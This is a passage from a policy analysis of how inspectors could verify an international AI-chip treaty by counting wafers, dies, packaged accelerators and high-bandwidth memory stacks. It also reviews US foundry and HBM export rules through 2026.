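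The first is a declaration of wafer starts, in which the foundry reports how many blank wafers it feeds into the line and which product each batch will become. Inspectors compare the report with the plant's purchases of blank wafers and chemicals, and with readings from counters fitted to the machines. They also compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms or undeclared equipment. Blank wafers are identical and easy to count, so starting the account here is convenient in the same way as weighing drums at the Blind River refinery. Each wafer that breaks or goes wrong during processing also needs an entry.

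Inspectors can also use the design and mask records. The foundry's control system logs which masks printed which wafer, so an inspector can check whether the number of wafers printed with an accelerator's masks matches the number declared as accelerators. The foundry keeps these logs and could falsify them, but numbering the masks and sealing them in storage between uses would make a false log harder to sustain.

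The third step is a count after wafer test, when probes have found which dies work. This is the first point at which the ledger can list individual dies. According to an interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*, a manufacturer can establish a device's ID at this stage and record it with the test data, which ties the ID to the wafer's number and the die's exact position. A dead die may not be able to report an electronic ID, so the ledger would have to list dead dies by wafer and position alone.

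Fourth, inspectors check what leaves through the plant gate. The usual precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors at the gates could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Wafers are much smaller than missiles, and a bare die the size of the one in Nvidia's H100 weighs about a gram and a half, so a courier could carry several thousand in a suitcase. Gate checks could confirm declared shipments and would make it risky to remove whole batches, but they could not be the main safeguard against die theft.

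The fifth step is supervised scrapping. Baker proposes that inspectors attend the destruction of discarded chips, with cameras running when the inspectors are away. The alternative in the same appendix is to store discarded chips until they are obsolete. That may suit old accelerators from a data center, but a foundry would end up storing many new dies, some of them working.

Finally, the foundry sends the dies to a packaging house, either as whole wafers or already cut. The foundry's shipping entry and the packaging house's receiving entry have to match die for die. Baker suggests using video surveillance and location devices in transit, and requiring chips to stay at a storage site for a minimum period so that the site's operator can't always claim that the items an inspector asks to see have just left. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. If that rule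 covered dies, the notice period could usually run during testing.

### What a false defect rate would hide

The count after wafer test is the weakest of these steps, because the foundry does the testing. The ledger must record how many dies were good, and a foundry that wanted to hide some could report them as defective.

A 300 mm wafer holds about 63 whole dies of 814 square millimeters, the size of the H100's die. Suppose defects fall at random, a single defect ruins a die, and the true rate is 0.10 defects per square centimeter. In the Poisson model, the simplest one for this purpose, the share of good dies is e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the defect rate. Here A × D is 0.814, so 44 percent of the dies are good. Now suppose the foundry declares a rate of 0.12.

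| | True rate (0.10) | Declared rate (0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dies without a defect | 44.3% | 37.7% |
| Good dies per wafer | about 28 | about 24 |
| Good dies per 1,000 wafers | 27,900 | 23,700 |
| Rejected dies per 1,000 wafers | 35,100 | 39,300 |

The difference is about 4,200 good dies that the foundry could remove as scrap. Each could become an H100 once packaged with memory. By the draft treaty's arithmetic, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the amount of training it prohibits, so 4,200 working together with no loss of efficiency would need about three days.

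Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers used somewhat under 380,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025, so 1,000 wafers is only about one day's supply. The same exaggeration applied to all of their wafers for a year would hide on the order of a million dies.

Random variation can't explain a gap this large, because at a known rate it would rarely move the total for 1,000 wafers by more than a few hundred dies. But only the foundry and perhaps its customers know the true rate, and it changes as engineers adjust the process. If the reported rate rises from 0.10 one month to 0.12 the next, an inspector can't tell whether the figure is false or the process got worse.

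Two outside checks would help. The first is the yield of smaller chips, because a line that makes accelerators often makes these as well, and the same defects fall on both. For a phone processor of one square centimeter, the yield should be 90.5 percent at the true defect rate and 88.7 percent at the false one. A foundry that exaggerated the defect rate only for accelerators would be reporting two rates for one line. The second check is the chip designer, which generally pays for wafers and knows how many working dies it gets from them, so the foundry can't falsify the ledger without the designer noticing. Collusion is most likely where the foundry and the designer answer to the same government, as they do in China's domestic supply chain.

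Partly faulty dies cause more trouble than a false defect rate, because one defect doesn't necessarily ruin an accelerator die. Designers include spare circuitry, and makers switch off the faulty sections and sell the rest. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, of which the product uses at most 132. At the true defect rate in the example, about 23 dies on each wafer have exactly one defect, and the maker can probably still sell a die if its defect is inside a processing block. The number of usable dies per wafer could be from 28 to 50 or more, depending on where the defects fall and which products the maker offers. That range is several times wider than the four dies per wafer that the false rate would hide. Salvage probably also helps explain why Epoch AI's estimate of typical failures is lower than the 56 percent given by the simple model, which assumes that any defect ruins a die.

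A ledger can avoid most of this by counting every die, good or bad. Article V of the draft treaty already has a suitable rule for finished chips. Broken or defective AI chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. Under the same rule, all 63,000 dies in the example must be either shipped or crushed in front of a witness. If the foundry ships 23,700 and keeps 4,200 back, only 35,100 of the remaining 39,300 arrive for destruction. The inspector can see that 4,200 are missing without knowing the defect rate.

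The foundry could fill the gap with dummies, so inspectors would have to examine some of the scrap before destroying it. Baker gives a formula for the size of a random sample, which in its simplest form is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where p is the desired chance of catching at least one false item, M is the number of false items and N is the total. With 4,200 dummies among 39,300 rejects, 21 dies give a 90 percent chance. If the foundry hid only 420 dies, inspectors would need to examine about 215. These are small samples for a day's production, provided that an inspector can distinguish a dummy from a real die that doesn't work. The best dummy would be a real die from a wafer that the foundry never declared, and the checks on wafer starts are there to find such wafers.

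Supervised destruction at the foundry would not cover dies that the packaging house later cracks or bonds badly. Those dies would also have to be destroyed under supervision, so a ledger that starts at the foundry still needs inspectors at the packaging stage.

### Phone chips from the same plants

Most leading-edge wafers become phone and computer processors, so a ledger that starts at the foundry would include the records of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

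Scher and colleagues reply that the side effects would be fairly small, because inspectors can easily tell accelerators from smartphone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialized circuits for matrix multiplication. But HBM is not added until packaging, and before then inspectors have only the circuitry on the die, which takes more skill to recognize. This answer to the phone-chip objection therefore works better for a count that begins at packaging than for the early start in Article VI.

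Two levels of accounting would answer the objection better. Wafers printed with an accelerator's masks would need full accounting of every die, including rejects. Other wafers would need only light reporting of wafer starts, product and mask set, so a phone maker would not have to disclose how many of its dies worked. The Additional Protocol treats uranium concentrate in a similar way.

A foundry could then try to pass off accelerator wafers as phone wafers, and Baker's formula can be used to estimate how many inspections it would take to catch this. In 2025 the world made about 3.4 million leading-edge wafers that were not for the four big accelerator designers. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 falsely labeled wafers among them, inspectors would have to examine about 7,800 a year, or 21 a day across all the plants. For 10,000 false wafers, the number falls to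 about 780. Baker estimates very roughly that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year during their stock checks at nuclear sites, so the workload is not out of proportion. Most of the wafers would need only a quick look, since a wafer of large dies has a grid of about 60 rectangles and a wafer of phone chips has several hundred, although a careful cheat would use smaller dies to make the difference harder to see.

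Light reporting for phone chips removes one of the two checks on a false defect rate, the comparison between large and small dies on the same line. Full die counts for accelerators make that loss tolerable, but a treaty that exempted phone chips and relied on declared defect rates would be easy to cheat.

The objection will weaken if AI chips take over the leading-edge production lines as quickly as they do in the forecast IFP reports, but accelerators made on older processes would still share their lines with ordinary products.

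The draft treaty would also restrict sales of ordinary chips. It defines advanced computer chips as those made on a 28-nanometer process or better, and members could not sell them to countries outside the treaty without authorization and tracking, even if the chips had nothing to do with AI. Chipmakers have had 28-nanometer processes for more than a decade and use them for many of the chips in cars and home electronics. The rule would have little effect on a company that sells mainly to members, but one with customers outside the treaty would face far more paperwork than the argument about smartphone chips implies.

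### What inspectors would learn

A foundry's most valuable property is its knowledge of how to run the process, including machine settings and the order of steps. It also holds its customers' designs. The governments most interested in inspecting TSMC have chip makers of their own, which could benefit from what an inspector noticed.

Baker counts the protection of commercial secrets among the pressures that shaped negotiations over nuclear inspections. Arms control agreements have usually protected these secrets by limiting where inspectors go. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could scan vehicles at the factory gate but could not go inside. A foundry could similarly keep inspectors off the production floor and rely on counters that report only the number of wafers passing through a machine, with cameras at the exits and where wafers are destroyed. *Verification methods for international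 AI agreements* (2024) describes inspections under other agreements as beginning with a tour, after which inspectors draw up a detailed plan, carry out the physical inspection and review the records. A foundry could use the planning stage to screen off its most sensitive equipment.

These measures protect recipes and designs, but they can't keep the defect rate secret. A ledger of how many dies the foundry shipped and how many it destroyed also shows what fraction worked. Foundries guard that figure because competitors and customers could use it in setting prices. Inspectors who count every die don't have to trust the foundry's reported defect rate, because they learn the real one. The treaty body could keep plant-level figures secret, as the IAEA does with much of its information, and publish only totals, but there are so few foundries that even a total could reveal a good deal. Baker notes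 that inspectors verify nuclear agreements without learning much about how centrifuges or missiles work, and says it is unclear whether AI verification could protect intellectual property equally well.

Cost supports the same conclusion as secrecy. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about 0.006 percent of gross world product in lost operations, compared with about 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. The figure is very rough and assumes that inspectors can verify a foundry's output without interrupting production. If they had to stop the line, the cost could be much higher. Automatic counters would avoid the interruption and most of the exposure of secrets, but a foundry would have to accept foreign instruments inside or beside its most expensive machines. It would want proof that they could not damage the wafers or transmit anything but the count.

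Starting at the foundry would also put the most sensitive inspections in Taiwan, which belongs to few international bodies and is claimed by Beijing as its territory. Scher and colleagues, who do not count Taiwan as a party to the NPT, point out that it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The existing agreement covers nuclear facilities, which matter much less to Taiwan's economy than its foundries do. Under the draft treaty, the inspectors would come from a technical body whose decisions China could veto, and Taiwan would have good reason to ask for guarantees about its security before letting them in.

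## The case for starting at packaging

Counting could avoid many of the problems at the foundry by starting one step later, at the packaging plant that joins logic dies to their memory. That plant produces complete accelerators, so inspectors could run them, measure their speed and record their serial numbers, and would seldom have to look at phone chips. People who prefer to start at the foundry reply that inspectors can recognize an AI chip well before it is finished. The choice between the two starting points depends largely on whether that is true.

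No published treaty proposal appears to start at packaging alone. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals without recording where each begins its count, but their own scheme and MIRI's draft treaty both start at fabrication and treat packaging as a later checkpoint. The nearest working example is the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, an export rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Under this rule, the export status of a die can depend on what a packaging plant later builds from it.

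### Counting at the packaging line

At final test, inspectors could watch the plant's equipment check whether each device works and how fast it runs. The package also has room for a readable serial number, which the maker can link to the electronic ID in the die. Anyone who later visits a data center could compare the serial numbers there with the ledger.

Starting at packaging would also ease two of the foundry's objections. A packaging ledger could list only devices that passed the final test, which would keep the foundry's defect rate out of the record. And because a few AI accelerator designers use most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, inspectors would see little of the business of companies outside AI. But the treaty body would have no record of a die removed before packaging.

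Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS lines at comparable scale or yield. Trade estimates from 2025 put the capacity of those lines at roughly 70,000 to 80,000 interposer wafers a month by the end of that year, about twice the level a year earlier. About 15 of the largest packages fit on one wafer, so full use of that capacity would mean around a million large accelerators a month. Inspectors could not examine every one, but they could test a sample. By the formula Baker gives for nuclear-style inspections, if 1,000 of a million entries were false, testing about 2,300 devices would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

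Packaging is spreading to more companies, but more slowly than demand is growing. TSMC passes some assembly steps to packaging houses such as ASE, Amkor is building an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, and Intel and Samsung offer their own methods. The US rule's list of 24 approved packaging houses gives a rough idea of how many companies could take part. BIS looked for companies that already handled logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below and had their headquarters outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Some of the listed companies mainly test chips, and most have never built anything like an H100, so the figure overstates today's competition for TSMC. The list also leaves out every Chinese packaging house, including some of the world's largest.

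### Rating a finished device

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. For each processing unit on the chip,

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

and the chip's rating is the sum over all its units. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Neural networks consist mostly of such steps, and the formula includes a 2 because chip makers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Nvidia's figure for the H100 is 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Scher and colleagues use the same figure to define one H100-equivalent in their draft treaty.

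Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The export rules adjust for this by multiplying operations per second by bit length to get total processing performance (TPP), so 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. A data-center chip falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, when its TPP reaches 4,800.

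A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid, because a designer could sell two chips rated at 2,400 instead of one rated at 4,800. The same category therefore also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies made on modern processes. The H100 has a density of about 19.4, more than three times the limit. A designer can lower the density by spreading the circuits over more area, but this soon wastes silicon. A second, milder category covers most chips of intermediate density. A chip with a TPP of 2,399 needs about 750 square millimeters of logic to stay out of both categories. It would use nearly as much silicon as an H100 and have 15 percent of its TPP.

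Both measures cover arithmetic performance but not memory, which weakens the case for waiting until packaging. The H100's processing blocks are already on the die when it leaves the foundry, and adding HBM does not change their peak rate. But packaging determines how many dies share a device, and the maker sets the number of active blocks and their speed at or before final test.

Export classification relies on the highest performance figure the manufacturer has published. Rival governments would probably want the chips measured. A January 2026 rule on licenses for some chip sales to China offers a precedent, since it requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify each product's performance (BIS, 2026). Applicants must also certify that the chips fall below set performance criteria (Federal Register, 2026).

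A test like this measures the device as its maker has configured it. If firmware limits the speed, the device could pass and a later update could remove the limit. Inspectors would have to look at the design to find the device's true maximum speed, and the design exists long before the package does.

### What a bare die reveals

Nobody can run a bare die as a finished product, so classifying it at the foundry requires substitutes for TPP. The due diligence rule uses process generation, die area and transistor count. The foundry already knows the process generation. The rule covers logic chips made at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it.

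The rule offers two ways to estimate a die's transistor count. The first is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. On a process that fits 140 million, a die reaches 30 billion at about 214 square millimeters. This usually overestimates the count, because real designs rarely pack the whole die that tightly. For an H100 die, it gives about 114 billion transistors, while Nvidia's figure is 80 billion. If even this high estimate is below the limit, the foundry can stop there. For close cases, the foundry can run standard design software on the layout file to get a better count.

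The number of transistors is a poor guide to what a chip is for. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion by the company's count, more than an H100. But a small die can be part of a very large accelerator. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies of roughly 115 square millimeters each, with the memory connections on separate dies beneath them. At 140 million transistors per square millimeter, one compute die would have about 16 billion. An inspector who saw only that die would see something smaller than many ordinary processors, with no sign of HBM.

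BIS had already encountered this problem. In 2023, it issued guidance warning foundries about products that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025, it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still meet the performance threshold, so foundries had no guidance on orders just below 50 billion. It also described how a customer could order a die with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, then pay a separate packaging house to build it into a product above the performance threshold.

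The table sets out how much an inspector could learn at each stage.

| Stage | What an inspector can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Design file | Die area, process, estimated transistors, arithmetic blocks, any HBM connections | Final speed, dies per package, whether the foundry prints this design |
| Finished wafer | Die area and process | The purpose of the die, unless a design file matches it |
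| Tested die | Which blocks work | Dies per package, final speed |
| Finished accelerator | TPP, performance density, amount of HBM, serial number | Whether the maker has held the speed down |

### How the foundry rule works

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule presumes that advanced dies are AI chips, so nobody has to identify AI chips at the foundry. When a foundry or packaging house wants to export an advanced logic chip, it must treat the chip as a controlled data-center chip unless someone the US government trusts vouches for it. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging houses, and in practice it matters mainly when a foundry sends dies to a chip designer or a packaging house. In its original form, the rule allowed three ways to overcome the presumption.

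| Who vouches for the chip | What they attest | Level that clears it |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | TPP and performance density | Below the 3A090.a limits |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | Approximate transistors in the finished package | Under 30 billion, or, without HBM, under 35 billion for exports in 2027 and under 40 billion from 2029 |
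| An approved packaging house | The same | The same |

The transistor count in the second and third rows covers all the advanced logic dies in the package, so eight small compute dies packaged together are counted as one chip. Until 2027 the limit is 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM. After that, chips without HBM get a higher limit, presumably because these chips are less likely to be accelerators and ordinary processors gain transistors every year. The January text does not give a separate figure for 2028.

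The initial list of approved designers has 33 companies, from Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon to Boeing and Texas Instruments. A datasheet from one of them is enough. Authorized designers are a wider group. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of countries friendly to the United States, and have no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, including answers to a questionnaire about ownership, suspicious payments and shipping arrangements. Every quarter, the foundry reports to BIS the names, models and quantities of presumptively controlled chips it sold to each authorized designer.

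Packaging houses need approval because their statements about a chip can release it from export controls. An applicant has to describe its ownership, keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The committee that decides on the application also considers the company's record of following export rules and its ability to prevent diversion.

Suppose an Israeli start-up that is not on the approved list orders a 7-nanometer die. Israel is outside the group of countries whose designers can be authorized, so TSMC could not rely on the start-up's own datasheet. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC could still ship without a license if it packaged the die itself in Taiwan and confirmed that the finished device had fewer than 30 billion transistors. It could also send the die to ASE, which is on the approved list, and rely on ASE's count. In both cases the deciding evidence comes from the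 packaging line, so the rule is a useful precedent for starting a ledger there.

The rule has large gaps as a way to count chips, however. The quarterly reports cover authorized designers but not approved ones, so they omit Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which account for most of the world's accelerators. The rule also doesn't require anyone to number the finished devices or show that the dies shipped equal the dies packaged. It was written to catch customers who lie about their chips, after TSMC-made dies had reached the Chinese company Huawei through an intermediary, so a treaty would have to add the counting requirements.

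### Changes since January 2025

BIS began revising the foundry rule almost immediately. In February, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry for category 3A090. In May, the Trump administration created a larger problem by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a companion measure that required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide. The foundry rule had relied on that requirement for its own worldwide reach.

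The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS that the announcement had left it unclear whether foundries such as TSMC could now send unpackaged advanced dies to non-approved designers outside China without making the checks. The chairman asked the agency to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. By mid-2026 the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) was advising clients that it did.

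The original rule required authorized designers to apply for approved status after April 13, 2026, and let them stay authorized for only 180 days after applying. A week before April 13, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31.

The most important change came in a November 2026 interim rule on Chinese companies' remote use of AI data centers abroad. BIS's announcement (2026) does not mention foundries, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists tighter controls on foundries and packaging houses among the main provisions. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). It narrows the ways to overcome the presumption for chips whose designer is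 neither approved nor authorized, and the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the change more broadly, as a worldwide license requirement whenever such a designer's advanced chips leave a foundry or packaging house. On that reading, the Israeli start-up can no longer rely on TSMC's or ASE's transistor count. The firm names Israel as a country whose designers will be affected immediately unless they already have approved status.

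*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that Washington had sharply cut back the "fast track" through approved packaging houses to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. It describes concern for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packaging companies, several of which were on the original approved list.

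The November change is evidence against relying on packaging houses to classify chips for customers that nobody has vetted. It is weaker evidence against using inspectors at a packaging line, who would make their own count. Under the US system, a packaging house vouches for the chip and officials may review its records. If a false customer hires an honest packaging house, the chip can still go to the wrong place even if the transistor count is correct.

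The industry's complaints concern the rule's cost and reach more than its technical method. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US industry's revenue, filed a formal comment (SIA (2025)) in March 2025. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, explains the compliance problem in more detail. It notes that the rule reaches chips with no connection to AI, since a foundry may be unable to export a harmless 16-nanometer chip if nobody reliable will attest to its performance.

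CSIS also expects the heaviest work to fall on foundries, which have to question their customers and check what packaging houses tell them. It cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders to Chinese plants for packaging, even plants that belong to approved companies. BIS predicted only 375 more license applications a year, but that figure leaves out the work of proving that a chip needs no license.

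Comments on the November rule are open until January 19, 2027. Nobody can say how many ordinary chips it will delay until foundries and packaging houses have worked under it for some months.

### Reading the design file

Supporters of starting at fabrication can answer that foundries already have the evidence they need. The designer's layout file, usually in a format called GDS, shows every shape on every layer of the die. Accelerators have large, repeated blocks of multiplication circuits. An inspector with suitable software could count those blocks and multiply by the highest plausible clock speed to get an upper limit on TPP before the foundry prints a wafer. A firmware limit would not affect this estimate. The file also shows whether the die connects directly to HBM.

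BIS considered design files but was doubtful about using them. Contracts between foundries and their customers could forbid the foundry to analyze the files, and a chip's performance can be difficult to work out from its layout. Under a treaty, governments could address the contract problem by requiring access as a condition of manufacture. The technical problem is harder, but an inspector needs only an upper limit on the chip's performance and can clear any design whose limit is low enough. There are also far fewer accelerator designs than accelerators, so specialists could examine each design once and then use the mask records to identify the wafers that carry it.

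Designs split across several dies are the hardest to judge from layout files. The file for one compute die does not show whether the customer will package one of them or eight. It could show connections for joining dies, and inspectors could ask for the files of the other parts, but the customer might still change the plan. At the packaging line, inspectors could see the finished combination.

Early recognition therefore works well when designers declare their products honestly. Nvidia has no reason to misdescribe an H100 die, so inspectors could classify it before packaging. Packaging matters more when a designer disguises the die by splitting the product, understating its speed or hiding behind a shell company. But such a designer also has a reason to package the chips out of inspectors' sight.

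### Where the treaties draw the line

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe AI chips as a subset of advanced chips and concede that "there isn't a bright line" between them and the rest. Their definition covers chips designed mainly for AI, and possibly other hardware that could be adapted for it, but they leave the exact wording to an annex. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators and leave open whether consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement.

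For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues avoid the difficulty by measuring clusters. Their limit of 16 H100s equals a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 253,184, and a second limit applies to total memory. Chips count if someone could set them up to train or run AI, regardless of what the designer intended.

A limit per cluster works in a data center, where inspectors can add up the ratings of the devices. A factory needs a rule for each item, and a limit per chip can miss hardware that a limit per cluster would catch. A buyer with 53 chips at the US threshold of 4,800 would have a cluster large enough to fall under the treaty. So would a buyer with 106 chips rated at 2,399, each of which could fall outside both US categories. A packaging ledger would therefore have to set its limit well below the American one, or record lower-rated chips by quantity and buyer.

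A treaty could use the US presumption to avoid needing a bright line. It could count every large advanced die as an AI chip from the foundry onward, then remove it from the record once inspectors at a packaging plant had seen it go into something other than an AI chip. An M3 Max die, for example, would be recorded and soon removed. MI300X compute dies would need a further rule because each is small. The obvious one is to have the designer declare how many dies share a package and let inspectors confirm the number at the packaging line.

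The American lists of trusted companies would be harder to adopt. They refuse approval to any company headquartered in China, which a treaty with China as one of its two leading members could not do. Inspectors would need the same access to packaging plants in China as in Taiwan, and their count, rather than a company's attestation, would determine when a die is removed from the ledger.

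## The case for counting high-bandwidth memory

Most leading accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which inspectors could count separately from logic dies. A government that hid logic dies from the ledger would also need memory that inspectors had not counted. In the earlier example, a foundry that overstated its defect rate could divert about 4,200 good H100 dies from every 1,000 wafers. An H100 has five working HBM stacks, so turning those dies into H100s would take about 21,000 stacks.

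A treaty could also start by counting only high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would keep inspectors out of the foundries. The main objection is that several companies now sell accelerators without HBM.

### Three suppliers and a fourth on the way

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron still make nearly all HBM. Most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips, according to Counterpoint Research. In March 2026 IFP reported that all three companies had sold their entire output for the year, and that Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. Samsung aimed to raise its HBM capacity by nearly 50 percent, to about 250,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2026. New plants at SK Hynix and Micron will not reach mass production before 2027.

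Memory may not be the tightest limit on accelerator output, which depends on whichever input is scarcest. IFP found that TSMC's logic lines and packaging plants were also oversubscribed. In February, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) described HBM supply and demand as converging because chip upgrades had been delayed and inventories had built up. The August edition still forecast a price surge in 2027.

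A ledger of memory stacks works even without a shortage, since an H200 uses six stacks either way. A shortage does help inspectors, because spare stacks are easier to divert than stacks a customer is waiting for.

The main Chinese candidate is Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which is new to HBM. Its share of total DRAM revenue rose from 4 to 10 percent in a year, according to Counterpoint Research. By September 2026 it had made a small quantity of HBM3E and sent it for testing to Alibaba's chip division and to Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders. It planned to start limited production around the end of 2026, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according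 to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One source told Reuters that the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design, but it did not name the manufacturer. A count that covered only the three big suppliers would miss this small but growing Chinese supply, which could stay entirely within China.

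Memory makers can also switch production lines between HBM and ordinary DRAM. TrendForce reported in June that SK Hynix moved capacity to ordinary memory when problems delayed its HBM4. The company could quietly move that capacity back, so the ordinary lines would need at least light reporting. Inspectors could recognize HBM dies on those lines by their vertical copper channels, since ordinary DRAM has far fewer or none.

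### Matching stacks to accelerators

A memory ledger would record each stack when the memory maker finishes it and track it to a packaging plant. The number of stacks the plant receives should equal the number in shipped accelerators, plus scrap, plus any change in inventory. Suppose a plant makes only H200s, each with one logic die and six stacks. Its account for one month might look like this.

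| Entry | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the month | 10,000 |
| Received from memory makers | + 600,000 |
| Inside 95,000 accelerators shipped | − 570,000 |
| Inside 2,000 failed accelerators, destroyed before inspectors | − 12,000 |
| Damaged before use, destroyed before inspectors | − 3,000 |
| Stock the records predict | 25,000 |
| Stock inspectors find | 19,000 |
| Missing | 6,000 |

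The missing stacks are enough for 1,000 H200s, but the account cannot show where they went. A thief may have sold them loose, a hidden packaging line may be using them, or the plant may have thrown away damaged stacks without calling an inspector.

Inspectors can narrow the possibilities by checking the die ledger. If 1,000 dies are missing as well, the most likely explanation is that the plant built 1,000 accelerators and left them off its shipping record. If every die is present, somebody removed only the stacks, and inspectors should look for dies from another source. If dies are missing but all the stacks are accounted for, the dies may have gone to a place that already had memory, perhaps from an old stockpile.

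Purchase records provide another check. A chip designer such as Nvidia decides how to divide HBM among its products, so its records should match those of the memory maker and the packaging plant. To defeat this check, all three companies would have to falsify their records together, though that is easier if they answer to the same government.

Inspectors would also have to confirm the number of memory stacks in each accelerator. The H100 package has room for six stacks but uses only five, so counting them by eye gives the wrong answer. A plant that secretly replaced one working stack with a blank in each of 95,000 H200s would gain 95,000 stacks, enough for more than 15,000 additional accelerators.

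Running the device would reveal a blank memory stack because the capacity would fall short. An HBM3E stack holds 24 GB with eight dies and 36 GB with twelve, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Six 24 GB stacks hold 144 GB, close to the 141 GB that Nvidia advertises for the H200, while five would hold only 120 GB.

Even an exact count of memory stacks does not measure computing power. IFP calculates that the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which use eight stacks each. Those B200s would have about 1.7 times the total processing performance of the H200s. To enforce a treaty limit on computing power, inspectors would also need to know which accelerators the plant built, and that information comes from the packaging line or the die ledger.

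The memory maker could cheat before the first entry as a foundry could, by reporting good items as defective. Low yields make this easier. If 300 of every 1,000 stacks at a plant like CXMT's worked but the company declared only 200, the other 100 could supply memory for 16 H200s, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored chips. Memory makers also rework some faulty output, so an item recorded as a reject can legitimately become good later. As with dies, the safest rule is to record every stack, good or bad, and destroy the rejects in front of a witness.

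### American controls on loose memory

The United States already controls exports of HBM as a separate item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a license to send HBM to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Exporters had to comply from December 31, 2024. The bureau presumes that it will refuse applications for Chinese companies and approve those for companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent are outside the restricted countries.

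The rule covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. This density is the stack's data rate divided by its area, or by the area of its package if it has one. BIS chose density instead of total bandwidth so that a designer could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. Each stack in the H200 supplies about 800 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimeters, a density of nearly 7. A GDDR7 chip, the memory in a current gaming card, supplies about 112 gigabytes per second from a package of about 168 square millimeters, a density of about 0.7. The test applies whether or not the memory meets the industry's official HBM standard, so a treaty could use it and avoid disputes over whether a product is called HBM.

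BIS's control on HBM stops applying once the memory shares a package with a logic die whose main function is processing. BIS then judges the whole device by its processing performance. A stack attached only to a small controller die still counts as memory. BIS also acknowledges that HBM sometimes goes into consumer electronics, so a count of HBM would include some memory that has nothing to do with AI.

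A license exception in the same rule requires a version of the reconciliation above. American and allied companies may send older HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging plants in the restricted countries. Only the designer of the finished chip can buy the memory, and distributors cannot handle it. If the plant's owner is not from the United States or a listed friendly country, the plant must return the finished chips to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the counts differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter must stop shipping until it explains the difference. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days.

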